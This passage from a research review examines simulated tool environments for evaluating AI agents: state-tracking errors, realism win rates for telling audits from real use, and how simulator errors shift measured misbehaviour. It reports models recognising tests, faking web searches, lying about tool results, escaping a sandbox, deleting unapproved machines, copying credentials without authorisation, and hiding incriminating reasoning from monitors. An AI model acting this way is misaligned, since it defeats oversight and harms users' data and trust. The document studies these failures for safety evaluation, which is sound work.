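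Average scores can also hide a single important error. On the scale that Saban and colleagues used, a state with one small inconsistency still gets 4 out of 5. If a customer record reappears after the candidate has deleted it, a judge might count that as one inconsistency among dozens of good responses, even though the evaluator might care about that record more than anything else in the run.

Giving the judge the real response makes its task much easier, but it still makes errors. Even with the correct response in view, Terra agreed with the researchers' provisional decisions on only 79% of 130 borderline predictions. Saban and colleagues therefore use a program instead wherever one can check the prediction.

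### Testing long runs in pairs

The most direct test would be to run the same long sequence of calls in a real environment and a simulated one. Researchers could let an agent work in τ-bench's imaginary shop, record several hundred of its calls, and send them to a simulator that starts from the same database. Wang and colleagues' paired comparison with Lark covered only single calls.

The simulator should see only its own earlier responses, never the shop's, so that its mistakes can build up as they would in an evaluation. The sequence of calls has to stay fixed because an agent that could react to a wrong response would make different calls, and the researchers could no longer compare the two runs step by step.

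A fixed sequence of calls creates a problem with invented IDs. If the real shop numbers a new order 9207 and the simulator numbers it 1144, later calls in the recording will refer to order 9207, which doesn't exist in the simulation. A program would have to translate between the two numbers, and it should also ignore differences in timestamps.

The researchers would also need to look for errors that no recorded call reveals. Every fifty calls, they could read every order, product and customer in both environments. They should read the simulator's records in a copy of its conversation, because the extra responses could repeat facts that the simulator would otherwise have lost.

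They could then plot the share of objects that are wrong against the number of writes so far, and repeat the test with different kinds of simulator, such as one that has only the history and one that keeps a written record of the state. If the share stays near zero over hundreds of calls, the objection that language models can't track state becomes much weaker. If it climbs, the plot will show roughly how many writes a simulated run can contain before the evaluator should use code to hold the state.

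## Whether simulated tool use can be told from real use

A simulator that loses track of changes can reveal to the candidate that the session is a test. Even a simulator that makes no mistakes can reveal this if it invents a codebase far tidier than real ones.

Researchers have tested whether models can tell simulated runs from real ones, and their results seem to conflict. In OpenAI's test, a judge model did about as well as guessing. In tests of Petri, judge models usually picked out the simulation, even after researchers had worked hard to improve it.

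### The paired test

The simplest evidence of evaluation awareness is a remark in the target's written reasoning that it seems to be in a test. But a model can suspect a test without writing that down, so researchers have also asked a judge model how realistic each finished transcript looks.

Kissane and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). The judge sometimes confidently rated real transcripts as tests. A rating of 2 for an audit therefore means little without the same judge's ratings of real work of the same kind for comparison.

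They prefer a paired test, which builds on earlier work by Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. The judge reads an audit transcript and a real one, knowing that exactly one is real, and ranks them by realism. The researchers repeat this with every real transcript in their collection and calculate

realism win rate = pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic / all pairs

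If an audit beats 5 of 25 real transcripts, its win rate is 20%. A judge that is suspicious of everything still has to choose, so its general suspicion matters less. The win rate also changes more gradually than the ratings, which clustered around a few values and could easily miss a modest improvement. Kissane and colleagues suggest using several measures, but found the win rate the most useful for improving audits.

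They also tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts, but abandoned this because long coding sessions exceeded the judge's context window and the judge could pick out the audit by features unrelated to testing. When the real transcripts were mostly short chats, for example, it identified the audit by its much greater length. Pairing makes this harder but doesn't always prevent it. If the real transcripts are all routine coding sessions, a judge can do well by always choosing the more dramatic transcript as the test.

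A win rate of 50% means that the judge can't tell the two kinds of transcript apart on average. A rate well above 50% means that the judge can see a difference but tends to mistake the simulated transcript for the real one. A better judge might interpret that difference correctly, so a high rate doesn't show that the simulation is more realistic than real tool use.

### OpenAI's test on coding rollouts

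OpenAI used a paired test on its employees' Codex runs. GPT-5.4 was both the original agent and the tool simulator, and GPT-5.5 was the candidate. The judge, another instance of GPT-5.4, saw the conversation up to the user's message, followed by the real and simulated continuations in random order, and had to identify the real one.

The simulated continuation won 11.6% of comparisons without the simulator's aids and 49.5% with all of them, and each aid appeared to help on its own. Williams and colleagues got these figures after eight rounds of tuning, in which AI agents revised the prompts, alternately to raise the simulator's win rate and to make the judge better at detecting the simulation.

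### Audits in which a model writes everything

Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits, ten for each of five scenarios in which a coding agent faces a test that no correct fix can pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, but used extended reasoning only as the judge. The real transcripts were 25 of the first author's sessions with Claude Code. Giving the auditor a library of real materials raised the average win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

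To find out what gave the audits away, the researchers had another model read the judge's reasoning in cases where it had correctly spotted the audit. They looked for four signs:

- The environment was too clean.
- The user behaved unrealistically.
- The scenario put artificial pressure on the target.
- The tool results were inconsistent.

With the library, the judge mentioned cleanliness much less often, and the user's behaviour and artificial pressure less often too. Inconsistent tool results were the one reason it mentioned more often, and the increase was slight. The judge's stated reasons may not be what decided its choice.

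The library helped much less in a higher-stakes scenario, where an agent learns that it is about to be shut down and replaced and has the chance to prevent this. The researchers compared these audits with 30 real transcripts, which included harmful requests and users in unusual situations. Even with the library, the win rate was close to zero. Rewriting the scenario in more realistic detail raised it to 15.0%, and adding the library to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Real users seldom put an agent in such a position, so the scenario itself looks like a test, however good the tool responses are.

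A judge can also rate real conversations as less realistic for the same reason. When Sonnet 4.5 compared pairs of real transcripts, it tended to rank harmful WildChat conversations as less realistic than coding sessions. Gemini 3 Pro showed less of this bias. A low win rate can therefore partly reflect a judge's tendency to treat harmful requests as tests.

Anthropic separates cues in the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals, from cues in the environment, such as inconsistent tool responses. Evaluators can usually remove the environmental cues, but they often can't remove the task cues without changing what they are testing. For example, a test of whether an agent resists shutdown has to include a threat of shutdown.

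### Filtering and refining the auditor's actions

Petri 2.0 tries to remove environmental cues with a realism filter. A separate model checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it, and returns it for rewriting if it seems implausible. On Claude models, the filter reduced voiced evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%. Revising the scenarios reduced it by 21.7%, and doing both reduced it by 47.3%. These are relative reductions in how much suspicion the targets expressed, so they don't show whether a judge could still identify the audits.

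*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* introduces critique refinement, which spends much more computation on each action:

1. The auditor drafts an action, such as a tool response.
2. An instance of the target model explains what makes the draft look like part of a test.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
4. Another instance of the target model compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like real use.

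In the main experiment, the auditor developed four drafts in parallel and revised each one twice. It then used the winner of a knockout between the four best versions. The experiment covered 149 scenarios and compared the audits with real chats and coding sessions. Each target model judged the audits of itself.

| Target and judge | Win rate with ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement |
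|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

Critique refinement did more for realism than a longer audit at roughly similar cost. In the longer audit, the researchers gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30, let it explore several branches, and picked the most realistic one. Sonnet 4.6's win rate was 18% with this method, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios.

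A more realistic audit may drift from its purpose. For audits of GPT-5.5, the score for how closely they followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell less for the other targets. Win rates also rose on the scenarios where the auditor stayed close to its instructions.

The same model criticised the drafts, chose between them and judged the result, so some of the gain could come from fitting the audits to what that model rates as realistic. But the targets also voiced less suspicion, as scored by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had no part in the refinement. This effect was less clear for GPT-5.5, which voiced very little suspicion to begin with.

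DISH runs the target inside a real coding scaffold. In tests on 12 coding scenarios and 12 rephrased versions, it raised Sonnet 4.6's win rate from 9% to 21%, but the other four targets stayed at 3% or below. Adding critique refinement gave the best result for every target, though GPT-5.5 reached only 9%.

All of these win rates are below 50%, but in an experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 as both target and judge, an earlier version of critique refinement raised the win rate from 66% to 83%. Haiku was probably misreading the differences it saw, since even ordinary Petri audits beat real transcripts 66% of the time. With the more capable Opus 4.7 in both roles, the win rate rose only from 3% to 11%.

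Meanwhile, Opus 4.7's score for voiced suspicion fell from 19% to under 1%. A model can therefore stop saying that it might be in a test but still identify the test when asked. The researchers regard voiced suspicion as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, and identification on request as probably closer to an upper bound.

Their most relevant experiment for tool simulation removes the suspicious story. They took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate a session from it. The judge compared each simulated session with the original for the same task. Critique refinement helped on all four targets and DISH on three, but combining the methods brought no further benefit. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the win rate stayed below 20% even with the better of the two methods. The story can't explain these low win rates, because both sessions began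 with the same real request.

### Realistic prompts are not enough

*Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to make the simulated user in chat audits more convincing. The researchers gave the auditor a tool that generates user messages with the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which predicts text and has no training as an assistant. They showed the model many real messages from WildChat.

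The tool was used in 50 audits for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor and the judge, and Sonnet 4 was the target. The real transcripts came from WildChat users in strange or vulnerable situations. When the judge saw only the first user message, the tool raised the win rate from 23% to 47%. When the judge saw the full transcript, the tool did not improve the win rate.

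The judge's reasoning suggests why. It cited unrealistic user behaviour in 7% of transcripts with the tool, down from 21% without it. But it still often objected to the harmful subject and to a storyline too neat for a real person in a crisis. When the judge mistook a real conversation for the test, it also often cited the harmful subject, but it rarely mentioned a neat storyline. The neatness is therefore probably a real flaw in the audits.

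The same could happen with tool responses. Each one might look real by itself, while the run as a whole looks staged because every search finds something relevant and every error is instructive. An evaluator who checks responses one at a time would miss this.

### Why the win rates can't be ranked

The table shows why comparing the results does not establish that OpenAI has the best simulator.

| Test | What the judge compares | Judge | Win rate |
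|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, coding runs | Two continuations of the same real conversation | GPT-5.4 | 11.6% without aids, 49.5% with all of them |
| Kissane and colleagues, impossible coding tests | An invented session and an unrelated real one | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% without the library, 32.8% with it |
| Critique refinement, 149 scenarios | An invented session and an unrelated real one | The target model | 1–14% without refinement, 6–26% with it |
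| Recreated Claude Code sessions | A simulated session and the real one for the same task | The target model | Below 20% on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 with the better method |

In OpenAI's test, both versions shared the same real request and everything before it, so the judge could find the simulation only from what came next. In most of the Petri audits, a model had also invented the user and the situation, so the judge could reject the audit because of these before reading any tool responses.

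The recreated sessions are the closest match to OpenAI's test, but Petri's auditor started from the user's first message, while OpenAI's simulator had a record of what the original agent had done and a copy of the code. The two tests also used different judges. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 judge the same audits, the two models differed dramatically in how well they could recognize them as audits.

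Comparisons within a single study are more reliable than comparisons across studies, because the judge and the type of real transcript stay the same. They give good evidence that OpenAI's aids, the library and critique refinement each made simulations harder to spot. To compare OpenAI's simulator with Petri's auditor, researchers would have to run both on the same real conversations and show the results to the same judge.

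### What a win rate of 49.5% can hide

Suppose that 1% of OpenAI's simulated runs were so obviously fake that the judge always caught them, and that the judge had to guess on all the others. The win rate would be

0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495

This is the 49.5% that OpenAI reported. One per cent is 1,000 runs in every 100,000, and some of the misbehaviour that OpenAI wants to forecast is much rarer. For example, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 falsely claimed to be working in the background in about 8 of every 100,000 chat responses. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 runs, there could be 100 obviously fake runs for every run that contains it.

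The calculation doesn't show that 1% of OpenAI's runs were obviously fake, only that the win rate can't rule this out. The share could also be larger, because the judge's mistakes can cancel out. Let f be the share of pairs in which the judge always catches the simulation, and g the share in which it always takes the simulation for the real run. If it guesses on the rest, the win rate is

W = 0.5 + (g − f) / 2

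A win rate of 49.5% implies only that f is one percentage point larger than g. f could be 1% and g 0, or f could be 11% and g 10%. The judge might well prefer some simulations, for instance when the real run contains a strange tool failure.

Running more comparisons wouldn't solve the problem. Even if the judge never preferred an obviously fake simulation, it would take about 38,000 comparisons to distinguish a win rate of 49.5% from 50% with 95% confidence. If only 10 runs in 100,000 were obviously fake, the win rate would be 49.995%, and distinguishing that from 50% would take about 380 million comparisons.

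Other features of OpenAI's test make it hard to know how far the result applies elsewhere. Williams and colleagues don't report tests of these points, so the points below are inferences from the set-up.

The simulator could copy responses from the original rollout, which was also the real run in the comparison, and no judge could fault a correctly copied response. The simulation's win rate should therefore be highest where the candidate behaved like its predecessor, and lower where it did something new. An average could easily hide this difference. If the candidate behaved very differently in 2% of runs and the simulation won only a quarter of those comparisons, a 50% win rate on the others would still give 49.5% overall.

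Eight rounds of tuning may also have made the simulator better at fooling this particular judge. Williams and colleagues don't say whether the final figure came from rollouts kept out of the tuning. The critique refinement study measured a similar effect when its researchers chose the most realistic branch of each long audit of Sonnet 4.6. The chosen branches had a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them, but only 17.6% when the researchers chose with half of the comparisons and scored with the other half. The effect in OpenAI's test may have been smaller, because the agents also kept strengthening the judge.

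The two continuations also came from different models. GPT-5.4 might have identified the real run by recognising its own way of working, or mistaken the simulation for real use because GPT-5.5's work was more capable. The published win rate may therefore reflect these effects as well as the quality of the tool responses.

GPT-5.4 both wrote and judged the simulated responses, so it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make itself. GPT-5.5, the candidate, might detect some of them. It can also test its environment during a run, for example by writing a file and reading it back, while the judge can only read what happened. But the candidate has no real run to compare with its own, and nobody has told it that it might be in a simulation. It could therefore be better or worse than the judge at detecting one.

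### Suspicion in real conversations

OpenAI also asked a model to classify single transcripts as real use or an evaluation. The model labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional evaluations, such as coding benchmarks and tests for scheming.

These rates come from ChatGPT conversations without tool simulation. GPT-5.2 wrote new responses to conversations from its own deployment, and separate instances of GPT-5.2 classified the results. The rates are good evidence that real prompts avoid the obvious signs of a test, but they don't show whether simulated tool responses look real. Williams and colleagues say they also measured detection on the coding rollouts, but they give no rate in the paper's text.

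Even for chat, similar rates don't prove that the two kinds of conversation are indistinguishable. The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied largely on obvious features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. A resampled conversation keeps the real user's message, so it would pass this check even if the new response differed from a real one in subtler ways. The paired test is harder to pass because the judge must choose between two transcripts.

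Two other measures gave similar results. The model's reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. The model reasoned about how someone might be overseeing or scoring it in 0.12% of real and 0.076% of simulated conversations. On all three measures, it showed suspicion slightly less often in simulation than in real use.

A model sometimes suspects a test when a tool returns an error or when a file has changed since the model last looked at it, though both happen in real use. The subject of a conversation can also make a model suspicious. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 real harmful requests from WildChat, the models voiced suspicion in about 1% of their responses.

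If real tools sometimes fail and the model using them sometimes wonders whether it is in a test, a faithful simulation should produce the same failures and doubts. A simulator whose tools always worked might make the model suspect a test less often, but it would imitate real use less accurately. Evaluators therefore shouldn't aim for a simulator that never arouses suspicion.

### A test that would settle the question

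In the cleanest test, the same candidate would do each task twice from the same saved state, once with real tools and once with simulated ones. This is safe for many coding tasks, because the real tools can run in a container without network access. For email or calendars, researchers could use test accounts. They could give the simulator the older model's rollout, as they would in practice, but they shouldn't give it the candidate's own run with the real tools.

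The researchers should use rollouts that were not used in tuning, and several judges, including the candidate model and a model from another company. They should also compare real runs by the new model with real runs by the old one. If a judge usually picks the old model's run as the real one, OpenAI's original design understates how good its simulator is.

A study would need to report more than an average win rate. Comparing win rates between runs that stayed close to the original rollout and runs that departed from it would show whether the simulator can handle new behaviour. Breaking win rates down by the number of writes would show whether simulated responses become easier to tell from real ones as the state becomes more complicated.

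Rare fakes need a different measure. A judge could score each run for signs of simulation, with a threshold high enough to flag only about one real run in 10,000. People could then read every simulated run it flags. If 30,000 simulated runs yielded no obvious fakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in 10,000 contains a fake that this judge can detect. This takes far fewer runs than the hundreds of millions of paired comparisons, but it would miss fakes that the candidate can spot and the judge can't.

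A developer could more easily check runs it already has. If a kind of misbehaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 runs, a sample the size of OpenAI's 120,000 coding rollouts would contain about 12 cases. People could read all 12 and look for tool responses that a real system wouldn't have returned. This would help them find misbehaviour caused by the simulator, but not runs in which the candidate behaved well because it detected the simulation.

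## Whether simulator errors change what an evaluation measures

Safety decisions depend on how often the candidate misbehaves, so evaluators need to know how far the simulator's errors shift that rate, and in which direction. Counting the errors a judge spots doesn't measure this, because the judge can miss a wrong tool response that changes what the candidate does next, or flag one that makes no difference, such as a suspiciously tidy list of files that the candidate never uses.

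The best evidence comes from OpenAI, which can compare a model's simulated behaviour with what the same model did in real use.

### Separating the environment from the requests

OpenAI forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT by having it continue conversations that users had with GPT-5.2. Such a forecast can be wrong because users bring different requests to the new model, or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated these two sources of error by also running GPT-5.4 on prefixes of conversations from its own deployment.

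| Comparison | What stays the same | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 resampled on its own prefixes, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Model and prefixes | Environment |
| GPT-5.4 resampled on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and on its own | Model and environment | Prefixes |
| GPT-5.4 resampled on GPT-5.2's prefixes, and GPT-5.4 in real use | Model | Environment and prefixes |

The prefixes differ in more than the users' requests, because they also contain the older model's earlier replies.

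Let F be the forecast rate of some misbehaviour, S the rate when GPT-5.4 continues its own prefixes, and R the rate in real use. Then

F / R = (F / S) × (S / R)

The first factor on the right is the error due to the prefixes, and the second is the error due to the environment. Williams and colleagues report each error as the ratio or its inverse, whichever is larger, so forecasts of half the true rate and twice the true rate both count as 2×.

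The two errors can cancel. If the old prefixes doubled a rate and the simulated environment halved it, the forecast would be right, and fixing only the environment would make it twice the true rate. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence of an accurate simulation unless someone has also run the model on its own prefixes.

For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the environment. Williams and colleagues estimate that their worst forecast, which was off by 21×, would have been off by about 2.5× with a perfect environment.

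### Calculator hacking

That worst forecast was for calculator hacking, the pretended web searches that first appeared with GPT-5.1. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11.0, so the simulation predicted a steep fall when the rate tripled. Assuming no change from GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by only 3.2×.

The gap between the forecast and real rates of calculator hacking is too large to be due to chance. OpenAI's sample from GPT-5.2's deployment contained about 200,000 conversations. A sample that size would include about 70 cases at the real rate, but only three or four at the forecast rate.

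The prefixes can't explain much of the 20.7× discrepancy either. If they caused an error of at most 2.5× in any category, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 (20.7 / 2.5). Even on GPT-5.4's own conversations, the simulation would have shown no more than about four cases per 100,000 turns.

Although the misbehaviour involves a browser tool, Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the environment error arose because they sampled from the model through a different pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this. They describe using a tool simulator only for the coding runs, not for ChatGPT. The case shows that an unfaithful environment can hide most of a misbehaviour, but it doesn't show that a language model writing tool responses would do so.

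Other categories also suggest that tools weren't the main problem. For lying about tools, such as inventing a result, the forecast was 198.2 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 206.8, even though GPT-5.2's rate had been only 65.0. But the forecasts were too low by a factor of 3 for encouraging emotional reliance and 3.5 for extremist content, neither of which requires tools.

Five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which made the model look safer than it was. This pattern may not hold for other models.

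The errors also removed much of the method's advantage over simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rates as GPT-5.2. Averaged over the 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than that assumption. But they were closer than the assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×. Williams and colleagues think their pipeline has a fixed bias, which matters most when there is little real change to detect.

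### Comparing one simulation with another

If the bias is fixed, an evaluator can remove it by comparing two simulations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) does this for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. It compares Sol's simulated rates with simulated rates for GPT-5.5, rather than with GPT-5.5's real rates. If the simulation multiplies every model's rate by the same factor k, the factor cancels:

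(k × r_new) / (k × r_old) = r_new / r_old

But the factor may differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a possible example. The simulation suggested that GPT-5.5 would present made-up facts as true more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that some of these cases were false positives caused by removing identifying details from the conversations, and that this might have affected the two models differently.

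A tool simulator could easily affect two models differently too. If the newer model tries to work around an error that stopped the older one, the simulator has to invent more of the newer model's tool responses. The newer model's rate then contains errors that the older model's rate doesn't, so comparing the two won't remove them.

The repaired ChatGPT pipeline still has some environment error. When OpenAI ran GPT-5.5 on its own prefixes, the median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be noise, but several for misaligned behaviour were too large.

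OpenAI also reports that the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. This is evidence that the model doesn't do it if the repaired pipeline can reproduce calculator hacking by a model known to do it. The old pipeline missed most of GPT-5.4's cases, so finding none with that pipeline would have been weak evidence.

### The same check with simulated tools

The coding runs offer a more direct test of tool simulation. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own coding conversations, with another instance of GPT-5.4 simulating the tools, and compared how often it misbehaved there and in the real runs. The rates were similar in each category, "just about, within error bars" in OpenAI's words.

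This is the best evidence so far that simulated tools can preserve the rate an evaluator wants to measure. However, the error bars for rare behaviour are wide, so a simulator could double the rate of a rare misbehaviour and pass the check. Suppose a misbehaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 real runs, and both samples contain 120,000 runs. The real sample would have about 12 cases. If the simulated sample had 24, the difference wouldn't be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p ≈ 0.07).

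Running a model on its own conversations is also the easiest case for the simulator. The simulator has a recording of what the same model did after the same request, so the new run is likely to repeat many of the recorded calls. GPT-5.5 will more often make calls that differ from the recorded ones, so the check is more informative about a model that behaves like its predecessor than about one that doesn't.

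### The forecast for GPT-5.5

OpenAI's simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more often than GPT-5.4 in most categories of coding work. To judge whether that matters, OpenAI had a monitor model rate the severity of each case from 0 to 4. In the later GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Severity 4 requires the behaviour to be part of a broader misaligned plan.

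Nearly all of GPT-5.5's predicted misbehaviour was low-severity. OpenAI put the rate of severity 3 misbehaviour at 0.01% for both models, and no run reached severity 4. GPT-5.5 was more likely to treat existing work as its own, ignore limits on what code it could change, or start making changes when the user had only asked a question. It could do any of these even when every tool works properly, so simulator errors probably matter less for these behaviours than for responses to a failed tool.

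The two models have the same reported rate for severity 3, 0.01%, or one run in 10,000, but rounding could hide a large difference. Each unrounded rate could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, so one model's rate could be almost three times the other's.

The forecast also drew partly on prefixes from OpenAI employees' work with an early version of GPT-5.5. This should have made the prefixes more representative, but it means employees were already using the model, and forecasting before any such use would be harder.

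OpenAI doesn't appear to have compared this coding forecast with GPT-5.5's real behaviour in any published work. The GPT-5.6 card covers only the forecasts for ChatGPT, and OpenAI says in it that its pipeline had changed too much for a fair comparison. OpenAI promises to prioritise such comparisons in future cards.

OpenAI has continued to use the method in later cards. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it gave the tool simulator the same four aids as in the earlier research. Sol judged the paired comparisons, and the simulated run won 42% of them. The simulation predicted more severity 3 behaviour from Sol than from GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases "of similar magnitude" when it monitored real internal use of Sol.

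That is the closest thing to a confirmed forecast for coding agents. It supports the direction of the prediction and, roughly, its size. But OpenAI doesn't state the two increases in the text, and employees may have given Sol different tasks from those they gave GPT-5.5. If the same monitor scored both the simulated and the real runs, its mistakes could also make the two sets of results agree.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the largest value in the card's chart of coding results is 0.00251, or about one task in 400. OpenAI warns that the severity levels in this card and GPT-5.5's aren't directly comparable, so this figure shouldn't be compared with the 0.01% reported for GPT-5.5.

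In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported another simulation, on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6's misalignment from the model's written reasoning. If it did the same for Astra, there could be fewer flags partly because the monitor did not detect some misbehaviour. Six days later, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say more about the limits of its alignment evaluations, including that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

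### When the simulator leaves out a failure

A simulator error can raise or lower the measured rate of misbehaviour, depending on how the agent responds to it. Tool failures are a good example because they often come just before misbehaviour.

Suppose tools fail in 10% of an agent's real runs. The agent misbehaves in 4% of the runs with a failure and 0.1% of the others. Its overall rate is

0.10 × 0.04 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0049

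or 490 cases per 100,000 runs. The table shows what happens if the simulator gets the number of failures wrong and everything else right.

| Simulated runs with a tool failure | Measured misbehaviour per 100,000 runs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 178 | 2.8× too low |
| 10%, as in real use | 490 | None |
| 30% | 1,270 | 2.6× too high |

In the first row, the simulator omits a failure in 8% of runs. Even if a judge caught every omission and had to guess on the other runs, the simulator's realism win rate would be 46%. A simulation can therefore have a win rate close to 50% and still miss almost two-thirds of the misbehaviour.

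Real incidents suggest that this example is plausible. In one described in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files. In another, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched for hidden login credentials and copied them to the machine running the job without the user's authorisation.

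OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes similar behaviour by an internal model that can work for long periods. When a resource it had been using disappeared, the model began logging in to other machines without a good reason. When its commands hung, it tried to kill every process it had permission to kill, but the command timed out before running.

A simulator could easily have prevented all four of these incidents by inventing whatever the request needed. If the user names a virtual machine that the simulator has no record of, the simulator would most naturally respond as if the machine exists. Sol would then delete the machine it was told to delete, and the transcript would look harmless.

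### When the simulator invents a failure

A simulator can also return errors that the real tool wouldn't. In an earlier test, for instance, some models rejected valid latitudes. If an agent received such an error and disabled the validation code to get its data accepted, the evaluator would record misbehaviour that wouldn't have happened in that run with the real tool.

The case is still informative, because the agent did disable the check and might well do so after a real error. But the simulator has distorted how often the agent faces that choice. An evaluator looking for dangerous behaviour might tolerate invented failures, or even add them deliberately, but they make the results unsuitable for forecasting how often the behaviour will occur.

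Failures affect measures of ability too. *Faithful Simulation of User–Agent–Environment Interactions for Scalable LLM Agent Evaluation* (NeurIPS 2025) tested agents in thousands of simulated scenarios and found that the reliability of the environment was the dominant factor in whether they succeeded. This is plausible because the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of calls. If each call has a 2% chance of failing, 82% of ten-call runs will have no failures. At 10%, only 35% will. Two evaluators could therefore give the same agent very different scores because their simulators fail at different rates.

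### When the simulator reports a false success

When the simulator wrongly confirms that an action worked, it is hard to tell whether the agent is honest. Suppose the agent edits dates.py and runs the tests. The simulator's output shows them all passing, although the real tests would have failed. When the agent tells the user that the tests pass, it is honestly reporting what it saw.

A grader who reads only the conversation will probably agree with the candidate that the work is finished. But if the evaluator also checks the code in a container, or a later tool response shows a failing test, the candidate's report will look like a false claim to have finished it, a kind of misbehaviour that OpenAI tracks.

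Documents made up by the simulator cause a similar problem. If the agent accurately summarises the bug report that the simulator invented for Zhao, a grader who has seen her real email may conclude that the agent made up the contents. To judge honesty fairly, a grader has to compare the agent's statements with the responses the agent received. Otherwise, the grader will blame the agent for the simulator's mistakes. The grader still needs the true state to judge the quality of the work.

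A false success can also hide dishonesty. An agent that would have lied about a failing test has no reason to lie if the simulator reports that every test passed. In another incident in the GPT-5.6 card, Sol updated a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, though it knew it hadn't. If a simulated script had returned a convincing result, Sol could have written the same sentence without lying.

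### When no recording shows what would happen

The simulator's errors matter most when the candidate does something no earlier model tried. OpenAI's long-running model was told to post the results of a training experiment only to Slack, but the experiment's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub. The model followed the public instructions, spent an hour looking for a weakness in its sandbox, found one, and published its work. Earlier models had given up on submitting to GitHub.

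Recordings of those earlier models would show the sandbox blocking a request, but not what happens after a model has been trying for an hour. A simulator has to decide whether each new attempt works. If it blocks every attempt, the evaluator will see the attempts but never learn what the model does outside the sandbox. If it eventually lets one succeed, the model escapes in the simulation through a weakness that the real sandbox may not have.

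Either response could look real. The evaluator could still learn that the model keeps trying, which is valuable, but an estimate of how often it escapes would mostly depend on which responses the simulator produced.

OpenAI says that its existing evaluations had not captured this model's failures. It doesn't say whether those evaluations included simulated tools, so the case isn't direct evidence against simulated tools. OpenAI later replayed some of the incidents to test new safeguards, and noted that randomness and an imperfect reconstruction of the environment might keep the model from repeating a bad action. Evaluators will often face the same problem, because if a misbehaviour doesn't recur in one replay, they can't tell whether they have fixed the model or failed to recreate the conditions.

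### What happens when audits become more realistic

Making audits more realistic has so far changed the measured rate of misbehaviour only slightly, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. If unrealistic simulation had a large effect on behaviour, the changes should have been larger.

Kissane and colleagues gave their auditor a library of real materials, but this didn't significantly change how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated on coding tasks. Sonnet 3.7, which is known for cheating often, cheated slightly more with the library, but the error bars were large.

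The study could easily have missed a moderate effect. With 50 audits of Sonnet 4.5 under each condition, a cheating rate of about 50% would have to change by roughly 20 percentage points to be statistically significant. The judge also still identified the improved audits about two-thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues call their result preliminary and suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain whether it is in a test.

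Critique refinement, which has the auditor revise each action to look more realistic, slightly raised scores for concerning behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. Both flattered users more, and Sonnet 4.6 also cooperated more with attempts at misuse. GPT-5.5's scores fell slightly.

These differences may come mostly from changes in the audits' content rather than from whether the models recognised the test. The researchers noticed that refined audits, besides being more realistic, tended to be less blatant and to develop more gradually. They suggest that this made the Claude models more likely to give in to user pressure, while GPT-5.5 faced less harmful scenarios.

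The same study's results for DISH, which runs the target in a real coding scaffold, come closer to isolating the effect of the environment. DISH made audits of Sonnet 4.6 harder to identify but left concerning behaviour roughly unchanged. However, a model still wrote most of the tool responses in those audits, so the results can't show what would happen if the responses were correct.

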